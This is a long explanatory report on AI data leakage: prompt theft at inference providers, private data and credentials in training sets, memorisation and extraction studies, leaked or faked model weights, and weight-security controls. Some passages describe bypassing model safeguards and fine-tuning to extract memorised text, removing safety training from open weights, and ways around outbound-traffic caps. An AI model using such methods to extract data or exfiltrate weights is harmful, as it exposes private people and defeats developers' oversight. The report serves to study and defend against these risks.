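His team sent nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained canary tokens, bait that consisted of a unique web address and false credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. As Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains, each secret existed in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, the researchers knew that someone had read that prompt, even without access to the provider's logs.

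At three or more providers, outsiders obtained the bait and tried to use it. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the worst case involved about 200 Amazon keys. The thieves tested some within hours and later made tens of thousands of requests with them. They almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers processed those prompts alongside the bait.

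The couple of hundred keys are a minimum, because the researchers can't detect a thief who copies a prompt but never tries the key in it. A provider with no recorded hits may still have leaked prompts.

Dragos also found that several resellers on a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging. Some US-based providers forwarded prompts to Chinese AI organisations. Techno-Science reports that someone in China opened one of the unique links 24 days after the researchers sent it, and several other devices opened it later.

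Links from zero-retention requests also received visits days later. The provider may have broken its promise and stored the prompt, but another company further along the route may have stored it instead, or an intruder may have copied it while the provider's server was processing it. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the remark that "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." A canary token shows that someone read the prompt, but not always whether they found it in a log or stole it. Repeated attempts to use an Amazon key point strongly to theft, whereas a visit to a link could come from an intruder, a curious employee or an automatic scanner.

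The providers' own explanations show how varied the causes can be. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises three of them:

- **Together AI** said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- **Phala** said that an attacker had broken into a server that was handling requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
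- **Novita** said that a wrong routing setting had sent some requests for models by the Chinese developer MiniMax to MiniMax's own service, from 28 May to 11 November.

Phala described an attack, and Together AI described an accidental disclosure that led to a theft. Novita had a configuration error that lasted more than five months, during which its customers could reasonably have thought that Novita was processing their prompts itself.

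OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some of them as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* identify the dropped providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December.

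Dragos sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. However, OpenRouter acted on the findings after its own investigation, and providers have admitted to incidents of the kinds Dragos described. The study is good evidence that some routes leaked, but Techno-Science notes that it does not show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations.

### What was visible at the moment of action

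In all four cases, the person or program could not see the relevant state when acting, though it was much easier to discover in some cases than in others.

ChatGPT's users came closest to seeing which mode they were in, because the text under the tick box described its effect. But they didn't see their own conversation in a list of search results.

A developer turning on Gemini could have worked out that an old key was about to become dangerous, but only by checking three places: the Google Cloud page that lists the project's active services, the separate page that lists its keys, and any public website where a key might appear. A developer who didn't already suspect a problem would have had no reason to check all three.

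OpenAI's server could in principle have checked a connection for an unread answer before reusing it. It relied only on the connection's place in the pool, which was the same whether or not an answer was still due.

The customers in Moore's study had the least information. They could see the setting they had chosen, but not whether other companies' computers applied it. The three breached providers didn't know about the thefts until Dragos told them, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Moore's team found out only because it had sent secrets it could safely lose and waited to see whether anyone used them.

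## How do private data enter training sets, and do models repeat them?

A company that finds a private page on its public website can usually take the page down within minutes. By then, a crawler, a program that automatically copies web pages, may have saved it for a training set.

### From a web page to a model

Suppose a clinic accidentally publishes a list of patients' names and phone numbers. The next day, a crawler saves the page for the Common Crawl archive. A week later, the clinic notices the list and deletes it. Some months later, researchers turn the archive into a dataset by removing spam and duplicates, and AI developers download the dataset and train models on it. Every copy of the dataset still contains the list that the clinic deleted.

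*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traced this route for CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images released in 2023 for research. CommonPool's creators took the captions and the images' web addresses from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. They published these as a table, with a program that downloads each image from its original site.

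This arrangement gives website owners some control, because the program cannot download an image that is no longer online. When Hong and colleagues ran it in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the images in their sample failed to download, although all had been available in 2023. But the table still contained the captions, some of which include names, and anyone who had already downloaded the images could keep them. By then people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets about 2.2 million times.

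Personal data can also enter a training set through copies on other websites. The researchers traced one military document, which showed a US social security number, to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the document out of the dataset.

### Working credentials in Common Crawl

Common Crawl also picks up the passwords and keys that developers leave in web pages. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security scanned the full December 2024 archive, 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. The company's software looked for text in the format of a credential and tested each match with the service it belonged to. It found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about one in every 1,000 pages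 in the archive.

This count involves no extrapolation, but it is a minimum because it omits credentials that owners had rotated before the scan and types that the software doesn't recognise.

The title claims more than the scan can show. Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's training data, and DeepSeek may have filtered out some of these pages. The company also didn't test whether any model repeats the keys. Leon was more concerned that models would learn from such pages to write keys into code.

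Sixty-three per cent of the credentials appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so the repeated keys are the most likely to appear in a model's output. Truffle Security worked with the services that had issued the most keys to revoke or replace several thousand of them, rather than trying to contact some 12,000 website owners.

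### Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million images, or 0.1 per cent, because they could not inspect all 12.8 billion. They used software to flag images whose captions or visible text might contain personal information, then checked flagged images by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and social security numbers.

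They did not estimate how many identity documents the full dataset contains. The software flagged government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions, but many of its detections were false alarms, so multiplying that figure by 1,000 would give a misleading total.

The researchers estimated how many résumés and covering letters from real people the full dataset contains. They ran a keyword search on a sample of one thousandth of the dataset and found 3,770 possible documents, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible, fake and irrelevant images left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept the document only if a public profile or news article matched it on at least three details, such as a job title or university. This left 168, which scales up to about 168,000 in the full dataset, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number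 is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and the check excluded real people with no public profile.

Many of these people presumably published their résumés on purpose, to find work. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities. For the other identity documents, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the owner had uploaded them or they came from a data breach. The audit shows that private documents reach training sets, but not how many got there by mistake.

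CommonPool's creators intended it only for academic research, and it is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on it. However, it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

### A definition of memorisation

A model can train on a phone number without being able to repeat it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, proposed a test for whether it can. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A string *s* is extractable from a model with *k* tokens of context if there is a string *p*, *k* tokens long, such that:

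- the training data contain *p* followed immediately by *s*, and
- the model produces *s* when given *p*, using greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable next token.

Suppose the clinic's page included the sentence "The night nurse's number is 555 0143". For simplicity, each word or group of digits counts as one token. Here *p* is "The night nurse's number is", so *k* is 5, and *s* is "555 0143". Given *p*, the model assigns a probability of 40 per cent to "555", 15 per cent to "on" and less to everything else, so greedy decoding outputs "555". The model then assigns 60 per cent to "0143", so greedy decoding outputs that too. The model has produced *s*, so the number is extractable with five tokens of context.

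Failing the test is weak evidence that a number is safe. Suppose "on" had a probability of 45 per cent and the other figures stayed the same. Greedy decoding would begin with "on", and the number would fail the test with this prompt. But chat services usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one would still output the nurse's number 24 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.6).

Passing the test doesn't always show memorisation either. A model that continues "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8" may be able to count. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) used a version of the test with 32 tokens of context and 32 of output. Many of the code samples this version flagged were boilerplate, standard passages that appear in many programs.

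### Repetition, model size and context

The main evidence on what makes memorisation more likely dates from before 2025. Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which had 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on a public dataset. The researchers chose many repeated passages, so their memorisation rates are much higher than they would be for typical text.

Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, but they reproduced passages that appeared hundreds of times much more often. The clinic's list, published once, would therefore be less likely to be reproduced than a key that appeared on thousands of pages.

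Larger GPT-Neo models memorised more, and each tenfold increase in size raised the extractable share of passages by 19 percentage points. To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an OpenAI model of similar size trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40 per cent, so most of GPT-Neo's matches came from memorisation.

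The models also reproduced more text when given longer prompts. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent when given 450. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi. When the prompt also gave the start of the constant *e* and named both constants, GPT-2 continued pi correctly for 824 digits. A test that uses a short prompt can therefore miss text that the model has memorised.

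### How much do recent models repeat?

When measuring memorization, researchers now try to exclude text that a model could have guessed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended.

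When a match had to be 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent measured on the comparison passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary prediction. When a match had to be 50 tokens long, the figures fell to 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent, so the longer match is much better evidence of memorisation.

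The rate for code is similarly low. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that the newer OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6 per cent of a set of Python functions almost word for word, while a reference model completed 1.2 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent of the set were functions that OLMo 3 completed and the reference model didn't.

The figures for famous books can be far higher. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only long, nearly exact passages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent when given the opening and asked to continue. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 per cent, but only after the researchers bypassed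 their safeguards. Most of the experiments with other books produced 10 per cent or less. Many copies and quotations of Harry Potter exist online, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private document that appeared on one page for a week.

A model may also have memorised text that no one could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, because it gave those passages higher probabilities than anything comparable in a newer book by the same author. But the probabilities were often tiny, and only 12.3 per cent of the book would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised"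 only if the model has memorised it and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

This would be a sensible standard for private data too, though repeating a phone number takes fewer correct tokens than repeating a page of a novel. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) sent GPT-J, an open model from 2021, 5,000 prompts that contained no personal information. The replies included an average of 374 different email addresses from its training data. The researchers checked each address against those data because models also invent addresses that look real.

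Fine-tuning a model on private records creates a similar risk. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested a model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. Depending on which part of the text was missing, the model recovered between 1.95 and 6.33 per cent of the email addresses in messages it had trained on, but no more than 0.12 per cent of those in other messages. The difference shows that the model had memorised most of the addresses it recovered from its training messages.

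These studies mainly tested models that developers have since replaced. *Priced Guidance* (2026) tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5, by giving it the titles of 849 research papers and asking for their methods and findings. Its summaries scored an average of 87.9 out of 100 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December. The drop suggests that the model had trained on most of the earlier papers and was largely guessing about the later ones. The scores don't show whether it could repeat the papers' text, because they measured only whether its summaries captured the gist.

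### Would an ordinary user see private data?

Most of these researchers were trying to extract training text, which few users do. Accidental disclosure covers only leakage that people can encounter while using a model as intended. In *Survey*, Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021) call this involuntary leakage.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave chat models everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a travel blog. Between 8 and 15 per cent of the models' text was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. The rates were similar in tens of thousands of real conversations.

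Many of these strings were stock phrases, and long ones were rare. About 2.5 per cent of the answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. People who wrote about similar subjects copied less than the models, apart from some film reviewers who had plagiarised. The models had probably memorised some of this text, since their news articles about events in their training data had almost twice as much overlap as their articles about later events.

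Aerni and colleagues did not measure how much of the copied text was private. Even 0.01 per cent of answers would be a large number for a service with millions of users, but most of those answers could be copying public text, such as software licences or instructions.

Personal details can also appear when a model malfunctions. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models almost no prompt and found that some produced repetitive nonsense, which often contained links to personal Facebook, Instagram or Twitter accounts. Some links may be invented, like the false email addresses, but nobody had asked the models for personal data.

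None of these studies measured how often a current chat service gives an ordinary user a private person's details. The low rates for exact copying suggest that this is rare, particularly for text that appeared only once, but a disclosure could still be serious for the person concerned.

### Keeping private text out of training

Filtering removes private material before a model can learn it. CommonPool's creators used software to find faces in the images, and their download program blurs those faces unless the user turns this off. Models trained on the blurred images performed about as well as those trained on unblurred ones. But in a test the software found only about 90 per cent of faces, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million of CommonPool's images.

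Stricter filters would catch more personal information but also delete more harmless text, and no one can check billions of examples by hand. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing some personal information can make a model memorise more of what remains.

Removing duplicates helps because models memorise repeated text more often, but it would make little difference to a list that appeared on only one page. For a key that appears on thousands of different pages, the developer has to search for repeated passages as well as repeated pages, which takes a lot of computing power for a large dataset. Carlini and colleagues still found some memorisation of passages with just a few copies. Slightly different copies matter too, because models can piece together a passage from them, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026).

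### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the finished model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise. If the clinic's list counts as one example, the model should behave almost the same as if it had been trained without it.

This is the strongest protection for text that appears once, because it works even if no one knows that the text is private. But it doesn't protect a key that appears on 57,029 pages if the developer counts each page as a separate example. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such training generally needed much more computing power, progressed slowly and produced worse models. Methods may have improved since then.

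### Blocking text in a model's answers

Developers can also train a finished model to refuse requests for memorised text, or check its answers with a filter. Both are much cheaper than training a new model and work for most users. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for excerpts in the style of 81 copyrighted books, and it never copied more than 26 words in a row.

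After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models on an ordinary writing task, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. These percentages count matches as short as five words, some of which could be chance, so the long passages are better evidence. Passages of at least 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of the children's novel *Coraline*. Fine-tuning on old novels that were probably in the models' original training data also led them to reproduce book text, but fine-tuning on newly generated stories mostly didn't, which suggests that the reproduced text came from the original training.

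Output filters reduced some of Gemini's scores in the same study, but developers have to specify what a filter should block. They can list famous books, but they have no list of the private pages that strangers published by mistake. A filter for anything that looks like a phone number would also block the numbers of shops and hospitals.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tries this by removing some of a model's attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. It then checks how many memorised passages the model still reproduces and whether its general performance has fallen. The tests used GPT-2 and other small research models, so they don't show whether the method would work on large commercial ones. *Beyond the Black Box* describes another method, "memorization sinks",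 which steers memorised text into particular parts of the model during training so that developers can remove it later. This can't help with models already trained in the normal way.

Developers also have difficulty confirming that unlearning has worked. A model could still contain the nurse's number even if a developer asks for it in a thousand ways and never gets it. GPT-4o, for example, showed no sign of having memorized its books until someone fine-tuned it. The surest way to remove the text is to delete it from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. For a leading model, removing one clinic's list this way could cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

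### Why correcting the source does not correct the model

During training, software repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual text and slightly adjusts the weights. The trained model runs without the web page or the dataset, so deleting the clinic's page doesn't change the weights. Developers also can't simply find and delete the weights that store one patient's details, because those weights aren't cleanly separated from the rest.

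Later models may not reflect the correction either. A new version often starts from an older model's weights, and developers may reuse a dataset they downloaded before the clinic deleted the page. A new crawl would omit the list only if no other website had copied it.

The patients also have little chance of getting the dataset corrected. Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, works with a service that lets people search for their own information and ask for its removal, but they must first suspect that it is there. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked to have them removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Removing the images from that website would have stopped new downloads, but it would not have changed existing copies or any models trained on them.

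## Have model weights been released by accident?

Several models' weights have spread earlier or further than their developers wanted, usually because someone passed them on deliberately or published them too soon. As of late 2026, there is no confirmed public case in which a wrong setting alone exposed the weights of a leading closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private. Such a leak would expose more than a user extracting a stranger's phone number from a model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep searching for training data without the developer noticing.

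Developers of open models publish their weights on purpose and accept the loss of control. People who have the weights can remove a model's safety training, a process that CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* calls abliteration.

### Copies passed on by people with access

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers, whom it said it would approve case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files then spread by torrent, a method of file sharing in which downloaders also send pieces of the file to each other. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

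Meta did not deny the leak when VICE asked about it. The company said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended sharing the model with researchers, and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that Meta planned to continue. The article also quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who said that most people didn't own the hardware to run the largest version. The smaller versions needed less powerful hardware, and a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which could run a compressed copy of the smallest one on a laptop.

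US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta on 6 June to ask how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse (U.S. Senate, 2023). They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal, according to a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). If they were right, Meta had taken a large risk, but the leak still wasn't an accidental disclosure in the usual sense, because Meta meant to give the researchers the files and whoever posted the link meant to share them.

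A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way. On 28 January 2024, an anonymous account published a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch commented on the model's Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

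A scan for accidental disclosures would not have stopped either leak, because the people who passed the files on did so deliberately. Meta and Mistral could have given outsiders access through an interface instead of sending them the weights. That would have suited Mistral's customers better than the researchers Meta gave its model to, some of whom needed the weights to study how the model worked.

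### Open models published too soon

In April 2024, a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2, a group of open models, and withdrew it soon afterwards. The team apologised on X, saying it had accidentally missed a required toxicity test, which measures how readily a model produces abusive text. It had not released a model for months and said it was unfamiliar with the new process. People who had already downloaded the weights put copies back online.

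This is a clear example of a skipped check, but Microsoft had always intended to give the weights away. By mistake, the company lost the chance to test the models, and perhaps change them, before release. If the test had found a serious fault, Microsoft could not have corrected the copies that people already had.

Other open models have appeared shortly before their launch. A torrent of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B circulated on 22 July 2024, a day before Meta published the model. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were briefly available on ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, on 28 April 2025, shortly before the company announced them. Someone may have made the Qwen3 pages public too early, which would make this the closest of these cases to a configuration error. The harm was small because everyone could download the same files soon afterwards, but the same mistake with a private model would disclose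 it permanently.

### The record for closed models

The best-known accidents at developers of closed models exposed things other than weights. Nolan reported that the Claude Code leak did not expose Claude's weights. The leaked xAI keys let strangers query private models, but there is no sign that the keys also let them download the models. Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (April 2026) reported that outsiders had gained access to Mythos by guessing its location. Although the headline uses the word "leaked", being able to use a model is different from having its weights. The Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models at an unnamed company might have allowed downloads, though no one has confirmed that it did.

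A working copy of a well-known closed model is unlikely to have circulated widely without anyone noticing. If someone had posted a leading model's weights on a public site, people would have downloaded them, run the model and compared its answers with those of the official version. Users who made this kind of comparison suspected Miqu's origin within days.

The public record contains much less information about quiet copying. A company might find that a storage account holding a checkpoint had been open to the public for a week, see no sign that anyone had accessed it, and never disclose the exposure. Anyone who did copy the file could use it privately or sell it, and would have good reason to keep quiet. Smaller or unreleased models are also harder to recognise than famous ones.

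Outsiders may not hear about a developer's security problems for years, so a lack of public reports doesn't prove that nothing happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns internally before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some details of these warnings had not been reported before. According to five people familiar with the matter, some workers thought the controls were so weak that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. The article doesn't report that anyone took weights, and OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security.

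### The Numbat claim

By November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face account, burner22, had published what it claimed were the weights of an unreleased Anthropic model. In *numbat*, the account described the files as a training checkpoint of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, with about 14 trillion parameters. The weights were said to fill 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes. If real, this would be by far the most serious leak of weights on record. The claim is unverified, and there are strong reasons to think it false.

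The uploader's main evidence was the name "numbat", which appears in a comment in the leaked Claude Code source as the name of an unreleased model. But thousands of people had read that source since March, and any of them could have used the name. The uploader also argued that the model's design was what one would expect from Anthropic, but a forger would have aimed for that. The uploader added that the numbers in the files were consistent with one another, which a program that generates random numbers in the right format can also achieve. The page has no sample of the model's writing, which would have been more useful evidence, and the uploader declined to explain where the files came from.

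Hugging Face lists the model at 6.8 trillion parameters, about half the number claimed, probably because of how the parameters were counted. The uploader said that most of the weights were four-bit numbers, two of which fit into one byte. A counter that treats each byte as one parameter would show roughly half the true figure.

The size of the files does not show that they contain a trained model either. The creator of *vacuum-16t* published a model with 16.5 trillion parameters, all of them zero. Hugging Face calculates the number of parameters from the description at the start of each file, without reading the weights. The site also detects repeated blocks of data and transfers each only once, so the creator sent about 692 kilobytes to publish 8.25 terabytes. Another empty model, *leviathan-19t*, then beat the record with 19 trillion parameters. A forger who used random numbers that never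 repeated would have to upload far more data, but would still avoid the cost of training a model.

The Vietnamese article *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* reports that the Numbat files were later found to be fake, because anyone could recreate their contents from the file names. Programs often produce "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If a file's name works as the seed, a short program can generate the file's contents. Real weights depend on the training data and every training step, so no one could recreate them from a name.

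The article does not name who made this discovery or cite any statement from Anthropic. But the finding is easier to trust than an anonymous opinion because other people can repeat the test on the public files.

### Why weights are harder to lose than a source file

A leading model's weights are much larger than most files that companies publish by mistake. The time needed to copy them is their size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, a fast office connection, and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second.

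| What someone copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Claude Code source map | 59.8 megabytes | Half a second | 48 seconds |
| A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits each | 3.5 gigabytes | 28 seconds | 47 minutes |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits each | 35 gigabytes | 4.7 minutes | 7.8 hours |
| One terabyte of weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
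| The files claimed for Numbat | 7.72 terabytes | 17 hours | 71 days |

These times assume that the connection carries nothing else and never slows down.

Size also makes some accidents almost impossible. A build tool can add a source map to a release unnoticed, but if a laptop program grew by a terabyte, the upload would fail or the first users would complain. Developers also have no reason to keep a closed model's weights near the release files, because customers' programs send requests to the developer's servers and receive only the outputs. Many engineers have source code on their computers, but far fewer people need a copy of the weights.

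A model's size offers much less protection if someone opens a storage account to the public, because the provider will send files to anyone as fast as the connection allows. The open 302.ai container held 22.72 terabytes, about three times the size claimed for Numbat. At 1 gigabit a second, a stranger could have copied all of it in about 50 hours, and the container was probably open for at least nine days. Microsoft's signed link gave access to 38 terabytes for even longer. Neither store is known to have held a leading model's weights, but both show that a company can leave that much data open without noticing.

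### Where the protection is thin

Smaller models are the easiest to release by accident, because their weights may fit on a memory stick or in an ordinary software package. Many companies train models of a few billion parameters for special purposes. These are less capable than leading models, but if a company fine-tuned one on customers' records, its weights could disclose some of those records.

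Compression shrinks larger models too. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits during training, and can often reduce this to four bits afterwards with a modest loss of quality. A model of 70 billion parameters then takes up 35 gigabytes instead of 140. Developers make compressed copies because they run on fewer processors, and each copy needs the same protection as the original. The Numbat page described the files as a compressed copy made for a testing team, while the full weights stayed on the training computers. The story appears to be invented, but it is believable because a real developer could easily guard its main copy better than a copy made for tests.

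Weights may also be on a partner's computers. A developer that sells its model through a cloud company, or runs it on that company's computers, depends partly on the company's settings and staff. Mistral could not ensure that every employee of its customer kept the model private. A contract can forbid copying, and encryption can protect the weights in storage, but they ordinarily have to be decrypted to run the model.

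Finally, a published download token can expose model weights almost regardless of where they are stored. If an employee publishes a token that can download a private model, a stranger can use it to fetch the files from the model-sharing site, just as the company's own engineers do. The site may not detect anything unusual about the download.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Because model weights are large, a developer can help protect them by limiting how fast data leave the computers that hold them. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 as part of the ASL-3 security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is one of the levels in Anthropic's policy for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. The measures also required a second person to approve some kinds of access to the weights.

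Limits on outgoing traffic are practical because text takes up little space. If 2,000 people are using a model at once and each receives 500 bytes of text a second, together they need 1 megabyte, or 8 megabits, a second. The developer could cap outgoing traffic from the computers running the model at 10 megabits a second without slowing anyone's answers. Copying a terabyte of weights would then take more than 9 days even if all the users stopped, and more than 46 days if they continued and left only 2 megabits a second spare. The security team would have a good chance of noticing a connection that kept sending for that long.

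The cap only slows the copying. If no one watches the traffic, or if the alarm goes off only when the cap is reached, a thief can take the weights a little at a time. A cap on each connection is weaker than a cap on the total, because a thief could use many connections at once. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying away a storage device.

For accidents, the cap's largest gap is probably the approved exception. A developer sometimes has to send full weights to another data centre or to a partner, and 9.3 days per terabyte would be far too slow, so it needs a faster route that bypasses the cap. If an engineer uses that route to send the files to the wrong storage account, or to the right one with the wrong settings, they end up where the cap no longer applies. The cap also wouldn't stop small items such as the text of the Claude Code source, a list of customers or a password, which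 would all pass in less than a minute.

### RAND's levels and developers' commitments

RAND's 2024 study of weight security set out five levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop. It illustrated their resources with rough numbers of people, time and money:

| Security level | Attackers a developer could probably stop | Illustrative effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
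| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

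RAND's security levels measure resistance to attack, so they apply only indirectly to accidents. If a company leaves a checkpoint in a public container, an amateur with no budget can download it, so that copy does not meet even SL1, though the company's main computers might still meet SL3. A claim to have reached a level therefore means little unless it covers every copy, including test copies and those held by partners. Some of RAND's recommended measures would also help with accidents, particularly keeping fewer copies and letting fewer people read them.

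Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its safety framework. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with certain weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google said its decision to adopt these protections might depend on whether other developers did the same. Anthropic designed its 2025 ASL-3 measures mainly to stop attackers without a state's resources, and excluded some sophisticated insiders from their scope. It has since rewritten the policy that contained these measures.

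The Indian Express reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, took charge of securing the company's internal systems and reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to this work in August 2026. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI that April, doubts that competition allows for much of this work. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect their work from the country's greatest adversaries.

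## How did secure communications come to send secrets in the clear?

Armies chose speed over secrecy long before AI companies did. They have had ciphers for as long as they have had radio, but have still sent many secrets in the clear, or unencrypted, so anyone who picks up the signal can read or hear them. Spies and police forces have made similar mistakes.

To encrypt a message, the sender combines it with a secret key, and the receiver needs the matching key to recover it. The ciphers were often good enough, but people failed to distribute the keys, reused them, generated them badly or spoke while the encryption was off. These failures had the same three causes as accidents in AI pipelines.

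### Configuration: Russian orders before Tannenberg

In August 1914 two Russian armies invaded East Prussia, the First under General Rennenkampf and the Second, further south, under General Samsonov. A single German army faced them. Its new commander, Hindenburg, wanted to concentrate his troops against Samsonov, which was safe only if Rennenkampf stayed too far away to attack from behind.

On the morning of 25 August, Hindenburg received two long plain-text Russian orders that German radio stations had intercepted. *The War in the Ether* (1952), an account translated from German material for the US Army intelligence magazine ASA Review, describes their contents. Rennenkampf's order showed how slowly the First Army would advance over the next two days. Samsonov's, dated 6 a.m., listed the positions his corps were to occupy, and Hindenburg had read it by 1 p.m. The Germans attacked the next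 day and had surrounded much of Samsonov's Second Army by the end of the month, and Samsonov killed himself. The Russians lost around 120,000 men, including 95,000 taken prisoner, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war.

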